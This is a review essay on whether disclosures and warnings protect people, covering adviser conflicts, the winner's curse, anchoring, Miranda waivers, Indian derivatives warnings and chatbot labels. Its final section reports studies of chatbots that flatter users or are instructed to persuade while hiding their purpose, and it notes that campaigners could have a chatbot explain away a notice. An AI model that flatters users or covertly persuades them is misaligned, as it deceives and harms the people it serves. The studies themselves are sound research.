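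Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Clients heard an adviser's estimate of a jar's value, then made their own guess and were paid for accuracy. Advisers with a conflict of interest gained when clients guessed high, and only some clients knew this. Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, and clients who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough.

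An invented example shows how this can leave a client worse off. Suppose the coins are worth $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, and the client subtracts $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $29, and the client, now much more suspicious, subtracts $4 and guesses $25. The warning quadruples the discount, but the client's error still grows from $3 to $5. Disclosure helps such a client only if it increases the discount by more than it increases the exaggeration.

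Advisers have two reasons to exaggerate more after a disclosure. One is strategic, since an adviser who expects the client to discount the advice can inflate it first. The other is moral, since an adviser may feel freer to be selfish once the client has been warned, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) calls moral licensing. As when customers blame themselves for not reading the fine print, the disclosure shifts responsibility onto the person it was supposed to protect.

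The client's problem is working out how much to take off. The informed user in the chatbot simulations knew exactly how the bot would flatter her, whereas a client learns only that a motive exists, as does a shopper who sees "Sponsored" beside a chatbot's recommendation. In a dissertation that shares the title of the coin-jar paper, Cain lists several reasons why clients discount too little:

- They think of bias as deliberate corruption. Much of it is unintentional, so a client who is sure that an adviser is honest may make no allowance for it.
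- They make an exception for their own adviser. Many patients accept that gifts from drug companies could affect doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being affected.
- They may take the disclosure as a good sign. A doctor who mentions her research funding can seem both open and unusually expert.
- They cannot fully ignore a number once they have heard it. In one experiment, people calculated a date from the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The irrelevant date strongly influenced their guesses.

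Clients would often find a record of an adviser's past advice more useful than a statement of the adviser's motives. By the end of the 1990s, stock analysts were issuing about 50 recommendations to buy for every one to sell. Eleven of the 16 analysts who followed Enron, an energy company, rated it a buy less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. An investor who knew about the 50-to-1 ratio could work out that "buy" meant very little, while one who knew only that an analyst's bank did business with Enron would just have known to be careful.

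### Following advice that one distrusts

Even a client who correctly discounts advice for the adviser's conflict of interest may find it hard to act on that judgment. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that disclosure could make people trust advice less and yet follow it more. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and adds that she receives a fee for each patient who joins. Before she mentioned the fee, the patient could have declined because the hospital was too far away. Now refusing may look like accusing her of caring more about the money than about the patient, so the patient agrees to avoid insulting her.

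Cain adds that people often feel they should satisfy another person's interests once both of them know what those interests are. In economic games, players give money to anonymous strangers they will never meet. A client who knows that the adviser will earn a commission may feel similar pressure, and may feel it much more strongly in person.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner about sycophancy that lowered trust in a chatbot but left its influence roughly unchanged. When a doctor discloses a fee, her influence can rise as trust falls. If this happens because patients are embarrassed to refuse her, privacy should help. The hospital could explain the fee in a letter and let patients reply by post, so that nobody had to refuse her in person.

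### When disclosing a conflict helps

Not every experiment has found these perverse effects. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews the conflicting findings. Some studies suggest that disclosure does less harm, or some good, where clients get feedback on the advice, dishonest advisers face sanctions, or professional norms restrain them, conditions that are absent when a client makes a single guess about a jar of coins.

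Cain and Banker are sceptical of the favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Participants can then ignore the advice entirely. A doctor's opinion may be mostly sound, so a patient cannot simply discard it, and has no way to pick out the part that the funding has affected. Cain helped to discover the perverse effects, so he is not a neutral judge of studies that fail to find them, but the objection is fair.

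Competition may provide some of the protection that people expect from disclosure. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. An adviser who wants to be hired again has a reason not to exaggerate if clients eventually find out what the coins were worth. That condition is hard to meet outside the laboratory. A homeowner soon learns whether a plumber fixed the leak, but a patient who recovers after an operation may never know whether it was necessary.

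Disclosure can also work by changing what the discloser does, even if clients never read it. A doctor might turn down a drug company's money rather than see it listed in public. The field evidence reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* is mixed. After Massachusetts introduced a disclosure law, doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. But they prescribed less of the generic versions as well as the branded ones, so it isn't clear that they were choosing better between drugs or that their patients benefited. A federal law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, and the companies ended up paying more money to fewer of them. In states that publish such payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more received more, so publicity seems to have deterred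 the doctors with the least at stake.

### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) draw the most sweeping conclusion from evidence of this kind. They argue that compulsory disclosure fails as a method of regulation because people do not read, understand or remember what they receive. For example, they say that almost no men with prostate cancer try to work out their chances of a cure and of side effects under each of the main treatments. If patients will not study the figures when their lives depend on it, customers are unlikely to study the terms of a phone contract.

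Their argument is strongest against disclosures that try to cover everything. Each new item seems a small burden to the lawmaker who adds it, but the reader has to read them all. In the first NameDrop study, people who felt overloaded with information spent less time on the terms. In an interview for NYU Law's *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler called disclosure "great in theory but a complete failure in practice", at least for software licences.

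The payday loan envelope is good evidence that disclosure can work. It gave a few dollar figures, compared them with those for a familiar product and reached borrowers before their next decision. The credit card notice also used dollar figures and compared two ways of repaying, yet it achieved much less. One reason may be that borrowers had the envelope in their hands, while the notice was one more item on a statement that many people never opened. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that a clear enough disclosure will work.

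*The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) proposes a way to keep disclosures short. Sellers would find out what terms customers expect, and could enforce a worse one only if they printed it in a warning box with a standard government border. They would have to keep terms that met expectations out of the box and list the most important surprises first. For example, a gym would leave its monthly fee out of the box but disclose there that cancelling takes three months.

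The proposal deals well with overload, and it gives sellers a reason to drop nasty surprises instead of advertising them. Marotta-Wurgler's finding about prominence is not strong evidence against it, because her shoppers still faced a whole licence agreement, while a box would contain only a few lines. Her other finding is more troubling, because if people who read one-sided terms buy the product anyway, stating those terms more clearly may not change much. Some of those buyers presumably thought the terms would never matter to them, and others may have had no better option.

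### Recognising manipulation and accepting it anyway

In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) looked for dark patterns in the screens that ask drivers of new cars to share data. Dark patterns are designs that steer or pressure people into choices against their own interests. On Honda's system, a driver who turned off data sharing also lost the feature that calls for help after a collision. Another screen had an "Accept" button and no way to decline.

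Some of these dark patterns are hard to spot. Twenty-six people with backgrounds in fields such as interface design, privacy and automotive security inspected the software, and five found none. A screen with no button for refusing is obvious, but noticing it doesn't give the driver a way to refuse.

The researchers showed 100 people video clips of such screens and asked how they would behave in future. Of the 98 who gave usable answers, 82% intended to read consent screens more carefully and 78% intended to go through each privacy setting, as supporters of disclosure would hope. A small minority expected to change nothing. One wrote, "Nothing. It's a car." Many of them had noticed the manipulation and wanted fairer choices, but believed that manufacturers "always get their way".

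A separate group of 49 people watched clips of car screens and shopping websites before and after a short lesson on dark patterns. The lesson made them much more critical of the cars. Afterwards, some thought they could protect themselves by reading carefully or changing settings. Others recognised the manipulation but felt unable to avoid it, because the companies controlled the screens or because they had no real alternative. The confident people did not think they were any better at identifying particular dark patterns. MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that the two groups differed in how much control they felt they had, not in how well they recognised the problem.

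The evidence for this is thin. The resigned groups in the first survey had between 2 and 12 members, nobody used a real car, and people who intend to read consent screens rarely do so when they see one. The researchers also sorted people partly by whether they felt able to resist, so it is unsurprising that nearly all of the resigned group said dark patterns were unavoidable. Still, the result fits the behavior of payday borrowers with large debts, who kept borrowing after seeing the same figures as everyone else.

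Such resignation may be realistic. A shopper who dislikes a website can close it, but a driver cannot replace the software without replacing the car, and may not want to give up crash alerts to keep a journey private. Better recognition would only annoy such a driver more. MohajerAnsari and colleagues recommend changing the choice itself by requiring manufacturers to keep every feature working when a driver declines to share data that the feature does not need. A driver could then refuse to share that data and still have the car call an ambulance.

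## Do warned negotiators, suspects and traders avoid bad deals?

People who have been warned usually go ahead with bad deals, even when they are free to refuse. A bidder can decline to bid, a suspect can decline to talk and a trader can close the app, whereas a driver may have to accept data sharing to keep a car's crash alerts. In several experiments, most people went ahead although they knew exactly what advantage the other side had. In India, stockbrokers have had to tell customers since July 2023 that nine in ten individual traders lose money, yet a record number of people took up trading in the year the rule began.

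Warnings can fail for different reasons. A bidder may not work out what a warning implies, while a suspect may understand the warning and still find saying no too awkward.

### Bidding for a company whose owner knows its value

Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, asked people to bid for a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, with every value in that range equally likely. It is worth 50% more to the buyer, who would run it better. Only the owner knows the value. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts it if it exceeds the company's value to him.

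Most people reason that the average company is worth $50 to its owner and $75 to the buyer, so a price in between should suit both. According to *Bounded awareness*, the MBA students who first faced the problem tended to bid between $50 and $75.

Suppose the buyer bids $60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth less than $60 to him, so the companies she can buy at this price are worth between $0 and $60 to their owners, or $30 on average. They are worth 50% more to the buyer, or $45 on average, so she loses an average of $15 by paying $60. A lower bid does not solve the problem, because owners would accept it only for companies worth even less.

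| Bid | Chance that the owner accepts | Average worth to the buyer if he accepts | Average loss if he accepts | Average loss per bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | $15 | $5 | $1 |
| $40 | 40% | $30 | $10 | $4 |
| $60 | 60% | $45 | $15 | $9 |
| $75 | 75% | $56.25 | $18.75 | $14.06 |

At any price up to $100, a successful buyer loses a quarter of what she pays, on average. The best bid is nothing.

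This is adverse selection, and the bidders have been warned about it. They know from the rules that the owner has better information and exactly how he will use it. But they also have to work out what the owner's acceptance would reveal about the company. Samuelson and Bazerman concluded that buyers act as if the owner knew no more than they do. A more useful warning would state the conclusion for them, which is that buyers lose, on average, a quarter of whatever they pay.

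Refusing to bid also has a cost. The company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner, so when no sale takes place the two sides together give up an average gain of $25 a share. The bets covered by the no-trade theorem offer no such joint gain. A different contract could make a sale worthwhile for both sides. If the buyer promised to pay 1.2 times the value an auditor later established, the owner would gain 20% of that value and the buyer 30%, so the owner's private knowledge would no longer matter.

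The same neglect appears in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment in which people bid for jars of coins worth $8 each. Their guesses of the value averaged only $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. The winner is usually the person who overestimated the prize the most, and bidders should allow for this.

### Why practice hardly helps

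Even people who have lost money on bad deals may keep making them. In *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) had MBA students play the company game 20 times for real money and showed them the result after each round. Only 5 of the 72 students learned to stop making losing bids.

Buyers have trouble learning from the results of single rounds. A buyer who bids $60 every time can expect the owner to refuse in eight of the 20 rounds. She can expect to lose an average of $30 in another eight and make an average of $15 in the other four. Her balance falls steadily, but she can blame each loss on an unlucky draw, and the occasional profit seems to confirm that the bid was sensible. The right answer, to bid nothing, also feels like refusing to play.

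The owner needs no skill to win this game because he only has to compare two numbers. A very simple program could do that, let alone an AI agent that bargains for a company. Sellers with both private information and bargaining skill would presumably do even better, though Samuelson and Bazerman found that informed sellers who set the price did not fully exploit what they knew.

### A formal theory of the mistake

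In standard game theory, each player correctly predicts how the others' actions depend on what they know. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) relaxes this assumption. Its players correctly predict how often the others will take each action, but underestimate how closely those actions depend on private information. In the company game, a cursed buyer knows that the owner will accept $60 about 60% of the time, but overlooks that he will accept only when the company is worth less than $60.

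A number written χ (chi), which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strong the neglect is. The buyer's estimate of what a company will be worth to her if the owner accepts her bid is a mixture of the naive answer and the right one:

estimated worth = χ × $75 + (1 − χ) × 0.75 × bid

If the bid is $60, a buyer with χ = 0 correctly expects a value of $45. A fully cursed buyer (χ = 1) expects $75 because she infers nothing from the owner's acceptance. A buyer with χ = 0.5 expects $60 and thinks she will break even, but she loses $15 on average, even though she has taken some account of the warning.

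The theory explains why people bid at all, but only partly explains how much. A fully cursed buyer who bids b thinks she has a b% chance of gaining $75 − b, so her best bid is $37.50, well below what the students offered. Samuelson and Bazerman's account fits the actual bids better. A buyer who assumes the owner knows no more than she does will expect him to value the company at its average of $50 and refuse anything less, so she will think she has to offer at least $50.

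Eyster and Rabin also applied their theory to auctions, voting and signalling. They report that with χ above zero, it fits a broad range of experiments better than the standard theory. That supports their theory, although a theory with an adjustable number can fit data more easily than one without.

The mistake may not come from misjudging other people. In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) turned the company game into a choice for one person. This kept the adverse selection but removed the owner, whose thinking the buyer could misread. People still overbid. Charness and Levin conclude that the difficulty lies in reasoning about what would be true if a future event happened. If so, warning people that the owner is clever or well informed will not help much, because they would make the same mistake against a machine that draws numbers at random.

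Cohen and Li (2022) propose a related theory in which people neglect the information in hypothetical events but learn from events they observe. Before bidding, a buyer ignores what the owner's acceptance would imply. If the owner then accepts at once, she may quickly suspect that she has offered too much, but by then it is usually too late to back out. A right to withdraw shortly after the owner accepts would give her time to act on the suspicion. Asking the owner to name a price first would also help, since the buyer could then think about a real offer instead of an imagined one.

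### Asking prices that sway people who know better

Even a buyer who understands adverse selection needs an initial estimate of what a thing is worth, and the seller can influence that estimate. One way is anchoring, in which a recently seen number pulls people's estimates toward it, as happened with the guesses about Attila the Hun.

In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents inspect and value the same house, giving them identical information except for the listing price. Agents who saw a listing price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The $18,000 difference in listing price therefore moved their valuations by about $7,400, or 41% of the difference. The figure for business students was 48%, so expertise gave the agents little protection. Few agents mentioned the listing price when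 explaining their valuations.

The agents knew that a seller picks the listing price, but they had no explicit warning about anchoring. Wilson and colleagues tested such a warning in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). They told people that a number in their heads could affect their answer to a later question, and asked them not to let this happen. The estimates of people who read the warning still shifted toward arbitrary numbers.

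Epley and Gilovich (2005) found that warnings and rewards for accuracy made people adjust further from an anchor they had come up with themselves, but did not help when the experimenter supplied the number. For example, someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from the freezing point of water, which she knows is too high, and work downwards. People who do this tend to stop too soon.

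Epley and Gilovich's explanation is that the two kinds of anchor work differently. A person who chose her own starting point deliberately moves away from it, so extra effort takes her closer to the truth. A number from someone else brings to mind facts that fit it. For example, a buyer who sees a high price for a house notices the new kitchen and the large garden rather than the damp. If she tries harder, she is likely to think of more facts of the same kind.

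The anchors that cost negotiators money nearly always come from the other side. A buyer who is warned that the first offer will be extreme has reason to distrust it, but she still lacks a better number. In negotiation experiments, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) found that whoever made the first offer usually got the better deal, but this advantage disappeared when the other person concentrated on their own target price or on how badly the first side would do without an agreement. A house buyer could get the same benefit by writing down what similar houses nearby have sold for before she looks at the asking price.

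### Suspects who waive their rights

Suspects questioned by police in the United States also face a more capable counterparty. A detective has questioned many people before, knows what evidence there is and may legally lie about it. Before questioning suspects in custody, officers must tell them that they may stay silent and have a lawyer present, and that anything they say may be used in court. This is called the Miranda warning, after a 1966 Supreme Court case. A suspect can refuse questioning by saying so.

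*Inside the Interrogation Room* (Leo, 1996) covers 182 interrogations, most of which Leo watched in person at a large city police department. About 78% of suspects who received the warning waived their rights and agreed to talk. Suspects with a previous conviction for a serious crime were almost four times as likely to refuse as those with no record. Experience seems to have helped these suspects more than it helped the bidders, perhaps because a conviction is a much clearer lesson than an unlucky round in a game. They may also have had a lawyer who told them what to do next time.

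Talking to police can hurt innocent people, who sometimes misremember times, contradict themselves and occasionally confess, although someone with a good alibi may be home within the hour. In *Why People Waive Their Miranda Rights* (2004), Kassin and Norwick staged a theft of $100 and had a "detective" question 72 people, half of whom had taken the money on the researchers' instructions. Of the innocent participants, 81% waived their rights, compared with 36% of the guilty ones. Many of the innocent participants said they had nothing to hide, and most agreed to talk even when the detective was openly hostile.

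The innocent participants presumably understood the warning but thought it was meant for guilty people. People who think scams happen to others show the same optimism, but these participants had a better reason for it, because they had done nothing wrong. They mistakenly assumed that the detective would be able to tell they were innocent. Every participant heard the warning, so the experiment does not measure how many more would have talked without it.

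The person who reads out a Miranda warning, like a seller or adviser making a disclosure, usually hopes it will have no effect. A detective can recite the warning quickly, treat it as paperwork, or say that he would like to hear the suspect's side of the story but needs a signature first.

Other people agree to requests because refusing is embarrassing. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Sommers and Bohns asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over so that an experimenter could search them in another room. In the first study, 100 of 103 people did so. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse.

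In the second study, the experimenter also told people explicitly that they had the right to say no. This did not significantly reduce the number who handed over their phones, and it did not make people feel freer to refuse. Those who only imagined the situation still underestimated the pressure.

The experimenter was not a police officer and had no power to punish anybody. A motorist stopped by an armed officer would probably feel more pressure to comply, although he might also have more reason to refuse. Sommers and Bohns modelled their notice on a common proposal for reforming police searches, and their result suggests that the proposal would achieve little. People generally know that they may refuse a request, but having to refuse in person stops them, as with the patients whose doctor disclosed a referral fee. Refusing a police officer may also look like admitting guilt.

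A rule could spare frightened suspects from having to ask for a lawyer. In California, suspects under 18 have to consult one before waiving the right to silence, but adults still have to ask.

### A warning at every login

Traders can refuse a deal in private, without embarrassment. India has given millions of them a blunt warning about the odds, though not in a controlled experiment. The warning covers equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or a share index. Nearly all individual traders in this market use options. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price up to a certain date, and expires worthless if the market does not move far enough. In the year to March 2026, 59% of index options trading took place on the day the options expired.

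The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), set out the warning in *Risk disclosure with respect to trading by individual traders* (2023). Since 1 July 2023, brokers have had to tell customers that "9 out of 10 individual traders" in this market made net losses, and that the average loser lost close to ₹50,000 and paid a further 28% of that in transaction costs. The notice must fill at least half of the screen, and customers cannot continue until they acknowledge it. The National Stock Exchange specified in *Risk disclosure with respect to trading by individual traders* that the notice must appear at every login, even if a customer registered for derivatives only wants to buy ordinary shares that day. New customers also see it when they sign up.

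So nobody has to remember this warning, and it comes from a regulator with no interest in making a sale. But someone who trades every working day acknowledges it about 250 times a year, often enough to stop noticing it. It also gives the odds of losing but not how much the winners make, so a reader could think of trading as a kind of lottery, in which most tickets lose but a few pay very well.

*Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*, a SEBI study (Patankar and Rath, 2026), reports that 87.7% of individual traders lost money in the year to March 2026, with an average loss of about ₹147,000. For individuals as a group to break even, the remaining 12.3% would have had to gain about ₹1.05 million on average, but they gained ₹122,000. A notice that showed the average gain beside the average loss would make it harder to mistake the market for a lottery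 with large prizes.

### Who wins when individuals lose

Before transaction costs, one trader's loss in this market is roughly another's gain. In the year to March 2026, individuals lost about ₹720 billion before costs, while firms that trade with their own money made about ₹445 billion and foreign funds made about ₹139 billion. Ten trading firms earned three-quarters of the ₹445 billion.

Algorithmic trading produced 97% of the foreign funds' profits and 96% of the trading firms' profits in the year to March 2024, according to a SEBI study reported in Business Today's *93% of individual traders incurred losses in equity F&O during FY22-FY24* (2024). Patankar and Rath put both shares at 99% for the two years to March 2026, but they count all the profits of any firm that placed at least one order by algorithm during the year, including profits it made in other ways. Only 47% of the trading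 firms met even that loose definition in the second year, so the rest made almost no profit between them.

CFA Institute (2025), a body for investment professionals, says that sophisticated algorithmic systems give institutions an advantage over individuals. An individual who buys an option because it looks cheap may be in the same position as the bidder for the company. If a professional is willing to sell at that price, it is probably not a bargain. *Financial Markets where Traders Neglect the Informational Content of Prices*, by Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos, applies cursedness to this mistake, with traders who do not fully consider what prices reveal about other people's information.

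The Indian figures cannot show how much of the loss comes from this mistake. Some people may enjoy the gamble and knowingly overpay for it. Transaction costs also came to about 27% of individuals' net losses in the year to March 2026, and people would have paid them even against opponents no better than themselves. Without those costs, 82.1% of individuals would have lost money instead of 87.7%.

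### Loss rates and participation after the warning

SEBI's first study, in January 2023, found that 89% of individual traders had lost money in the year to March 2022, according to Rediff's *Sebi Study*. Later studies used different samples, revised this figure to 90.2% and added later years. The loss figures below are based on data from roughly 83% to 92% of individual traders, depending on the year, while the trader counts cover the whole market.

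| Year to March | Individual traders | First-time traders | Share who lost money after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1 million | 3.0 million | 90.2% |
| 2023 | 6.7 million | 3.0 million | 91.7% |
| 2024 (warning from July 2023) | 9.6 million | 4.3 million | 91.1% |
| 2025 (restrictions from November 2024) | 10.6 million | 3.4 million | 90.9% |
| 2026 | 8.8 million | 2.1 million | 87.7% |

People are more likely to have a net loss over longer periods. SEBI (2024) reported that 93% of individuals lost money over the three years to March 2024, and the figure for the five years to March 2026 is 95.6%.

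The loss rate is a poor test of the warning because it covers only people who traded. A warning that persuaded half of would-be traders to stay away would be a success even if nine in ten of the rest lost money. The number of traders is a better measure, and it rose by 43% in the year the warning began, after rising by 30% the year before. The number of first-time traders reached its highest level in the 11 years that Patankar and Rath cover.

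That does not prove that the warning failed, because even more people might have joined without it. Patankar and Rath connect the boom with rising share prices, trading apps, lower costs and new contracts that expired every week and needed little money. Every broker had to introduce the warning on the same date, so there is no group of similar traders who did not see it. The only safe conclusion is that any deterrent effect was too weak to stop the boom.

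### What happened after the trading restrictions

SEBI then changed the trading rules. In November 2024, it allowed each exchange to offer weekly contracts on only one index and required option sellers to set aside more money on expiry days. It also raised the minimum size of index contracts, and from February 2025 it made buyers pay for options up front. The government had already raised the tax on derivatives trading in October.

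The number of individuals trading per quarter fell 25%, from 6.75 million in July to September 2024 to 5.04 million in January to March 2025. It had already begun to fall before the restrictions, from a peak of 6.85 million in the spring. SEBI's *Comparative study of growth in Equity Derivatives Segment vis-à-vis Cash Market* warns that causes are hard to establish because so many things affect trading volumes, and Patankar and Rath repeat the warning.

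The number of people trading index options fell by about 27%, while the number trading options on individual shares fell by only 9%. The tax rise applied to both, but the main restrictions applied to index contracts, which suggests that the restrictions had some effect. However, index options may also have attracted more casual traders, who would have been the first to leave anyway.

The number of traders in SEBI's sample fell by 20% in the year to March 2026. Their total net losses fell slightly less, by 18%, from ₹1.12 trillion to ₹917 billion, because most of the people who left were small traders. The average loss per trader rose slightly, to about ₹117,000. Daily trading in index options fell by 17% after the restrictions, but by March 2026 it was 87% higher than in November 2024. The share of traders who lost money fell from 90.9% to 87.7%, but Patankar and Rath do not treat this as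 proof that those who stayed were trading better, because so many people had left.

### Why losing traders carry on

Many Indian traders have already lost money, which is a more personal warning than the one on their screens. *SEBI's latest analysis of profits & losses in the equity derivatives segment* reports that 76% of the 2.4 million people who lost money in both the year to March 2022 and the year to March 2023 traded again the following year. Only 8.3% of those who carried on made a profit that year. Open's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports similar results in the latest figures, where about 90% of people who continued after two losing years lost again in the next.

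In the year to March 2026, returning traders were about as likely to lose money as new ones (87.7% compared with 87.8%). The returning traders lost more than twice as much on average because they traded on a larger scale.

In *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), Rachana Baid, dean of the National Institute of Securities Markets, a training body that SEBI set up, offers the explanation that traders see the nine-in-ten figure as "a statistic about strangers". Traders with large shareholdings lost money less often. Over the two years to March 2026, 58% of those with shareholdings above ₹100 million lost money, compared with 93% of those with no shares or less than ₹50,000 worth. That second group made up 72% of all traders, so the official warning slightly understates the danger for most people who read it.

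Baid suggests showing customers their own results instead. At every login, they would see how much they had gained or lost since opening the account, after all costs and as a share of their capital. Customers would find it harder to dismiss this figure as a fact about somebody else, and it would correct the memory of anyone who recalls wins better than losses. The proposal resembles the lesson on deceptive advertising that worked only for students who had seen evidence of their own mistake.

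Baid's own figures give some reason for doubt. Among people who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years, 88% kept trading, and more than 95% of those lost again. People who had gained more than ₹1 million also continued at a rate of 88%, compared with only 53% to 55% of people who had won or lost less than ₹100,000. The heavy losers almost certainly knew they were losing, and Baid thinks they carried on because stopping would have made the loss final. For someone trying to win the money back, seeing a large loss at every login could be a reason to place another trade. A personal record might therefore work best early on, before a customer has lost enough to start chasing the losses.

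Baid wants SEBI to test such measures in randomised trials before making any compulsory. The largest brokers could run one fairly easily, since SEBI already requires them to keep each customer's profits and losses for at least five years. They could show some new customers the nine-in-ten notice and others their own results, then compare how much each group traded and lost afterwards.

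## Do warnings work against persuasive or flattering AI?

Warnings have cut the effect of chatbots that argue for a political position by about half. Labels on a flattering chatbot have made people trust it slightly less, but have had little or no detectable effect on what they conclude from talking to it. Labels that only identify a chatbot as AI have had no detectable effect on its influence.

### Warning people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

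Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Their notice said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make honest mistakes but "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". It added that people can prompt these models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with a chatbot that used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined answers to four questions about housing with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

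The first experiment gives the firmer evidence. The warning reduced the shift in attitudes by 1.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second experiment, the interval for the general warning ran from zero to 6.5 points. Revealing the chatbot's side had no detectable benefit in that experiment, but the study was too small to rule out an extra reduction of about three points.

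The overall figure of 48% depends on how Orchinik and Rand combined the results. They calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and each style of argument, then pooled the percentages. When they pooled points instead, the warning removed 2.1 points, compared with the average of 8.4 points that unwarned people had moved, which suggests a reduction of only a quarter. The two averages weight the experiments differently, so a quarter is not a better estimate than a half. But the true figure is less certain than the published interval of 37% to 60% implies. Some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whether or not they have talked to a chatbot.

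A British experiment also found a reduction of about half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults talk to a chatbot that promoted a policy with facts and evidence. One group saw no label, and another saw a card and a banner saying the chatbot was AI. For a third group, the card also said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

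| | No label | AI label | AI label and stated intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| People who voiced disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Feeling of having been deceived (1 to 7) | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The researchers estimated that stating the intent reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, which they had chosen because AI had moved opinion on them before. People who saw the full card wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group and were more likely to look for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, so they had not simply lost interest.

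The card disclosed the chatbot's purpose, method and concealment together, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. Participants also had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, which a real notice might not require, and even then 21% did not correctly recall the statement of intent afterwards. In an exploratory analysis, the estimated reduction was 8.6 points for people who recalled it, compared with 6.7 for everyone given the card. The chatbot was also not told what its users had read. People running a real campaign could tell their chatbot about the notice and have it prepare an innocent explanation, as scammers did with the signs in gift-card shops.

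Neither team measured attitudes again later or tested a notice people had already seen many times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken with repeated exposure.

### Labels that only say "this is AI"

The AI label in the British experiment was easy to see, and 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. Yet it didn't change the chatbot's influence or how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. The results rule out an effect on attitudes of more than about two points in either direction, at 90% confidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people learned nothing new from the label. In the group without a label, 98% already knew that they were talking to an AI chatbot, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

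An experiment in which the label told readers something they didn't already know gave the same result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 801 people a reply to someone describing a personal dispute. An AI had written every reply, but they told some readers that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Readers who were told it was an AI trusted the adviser less and rated the advice lower, but a flattering reply affected their judgement of the dispute about as much as it affected the other readers' judgement.

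A label like this can fail even when people learn something new from it. It identifies the source without giving a reason to think the advice is wrong. Earlier studies that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found much the same for written political messages and conversations about conspiracy theories. A label may still be useful on a video or post in a social media feed, where people often cannot tell who or what made it.

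### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Flattery is common in chatbots. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

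Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot treated some people's behaviour as justified and disapproved of other people's. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

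Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the flattering version with 2,610 people and varied the banner above the chat window. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third also warned that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table shows each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the last two outcomes.

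| | AI only | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | None detectable | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its abilities | None detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | None detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Users' sense of being in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

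None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on either of the last two outcomes, but that does not prove they were useless. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect of interest. For the two warnings about flattery, three of the four intervals on these outcomes include a benefit larger than that. The fourth, for the harm warning's effect on making amends, does not.

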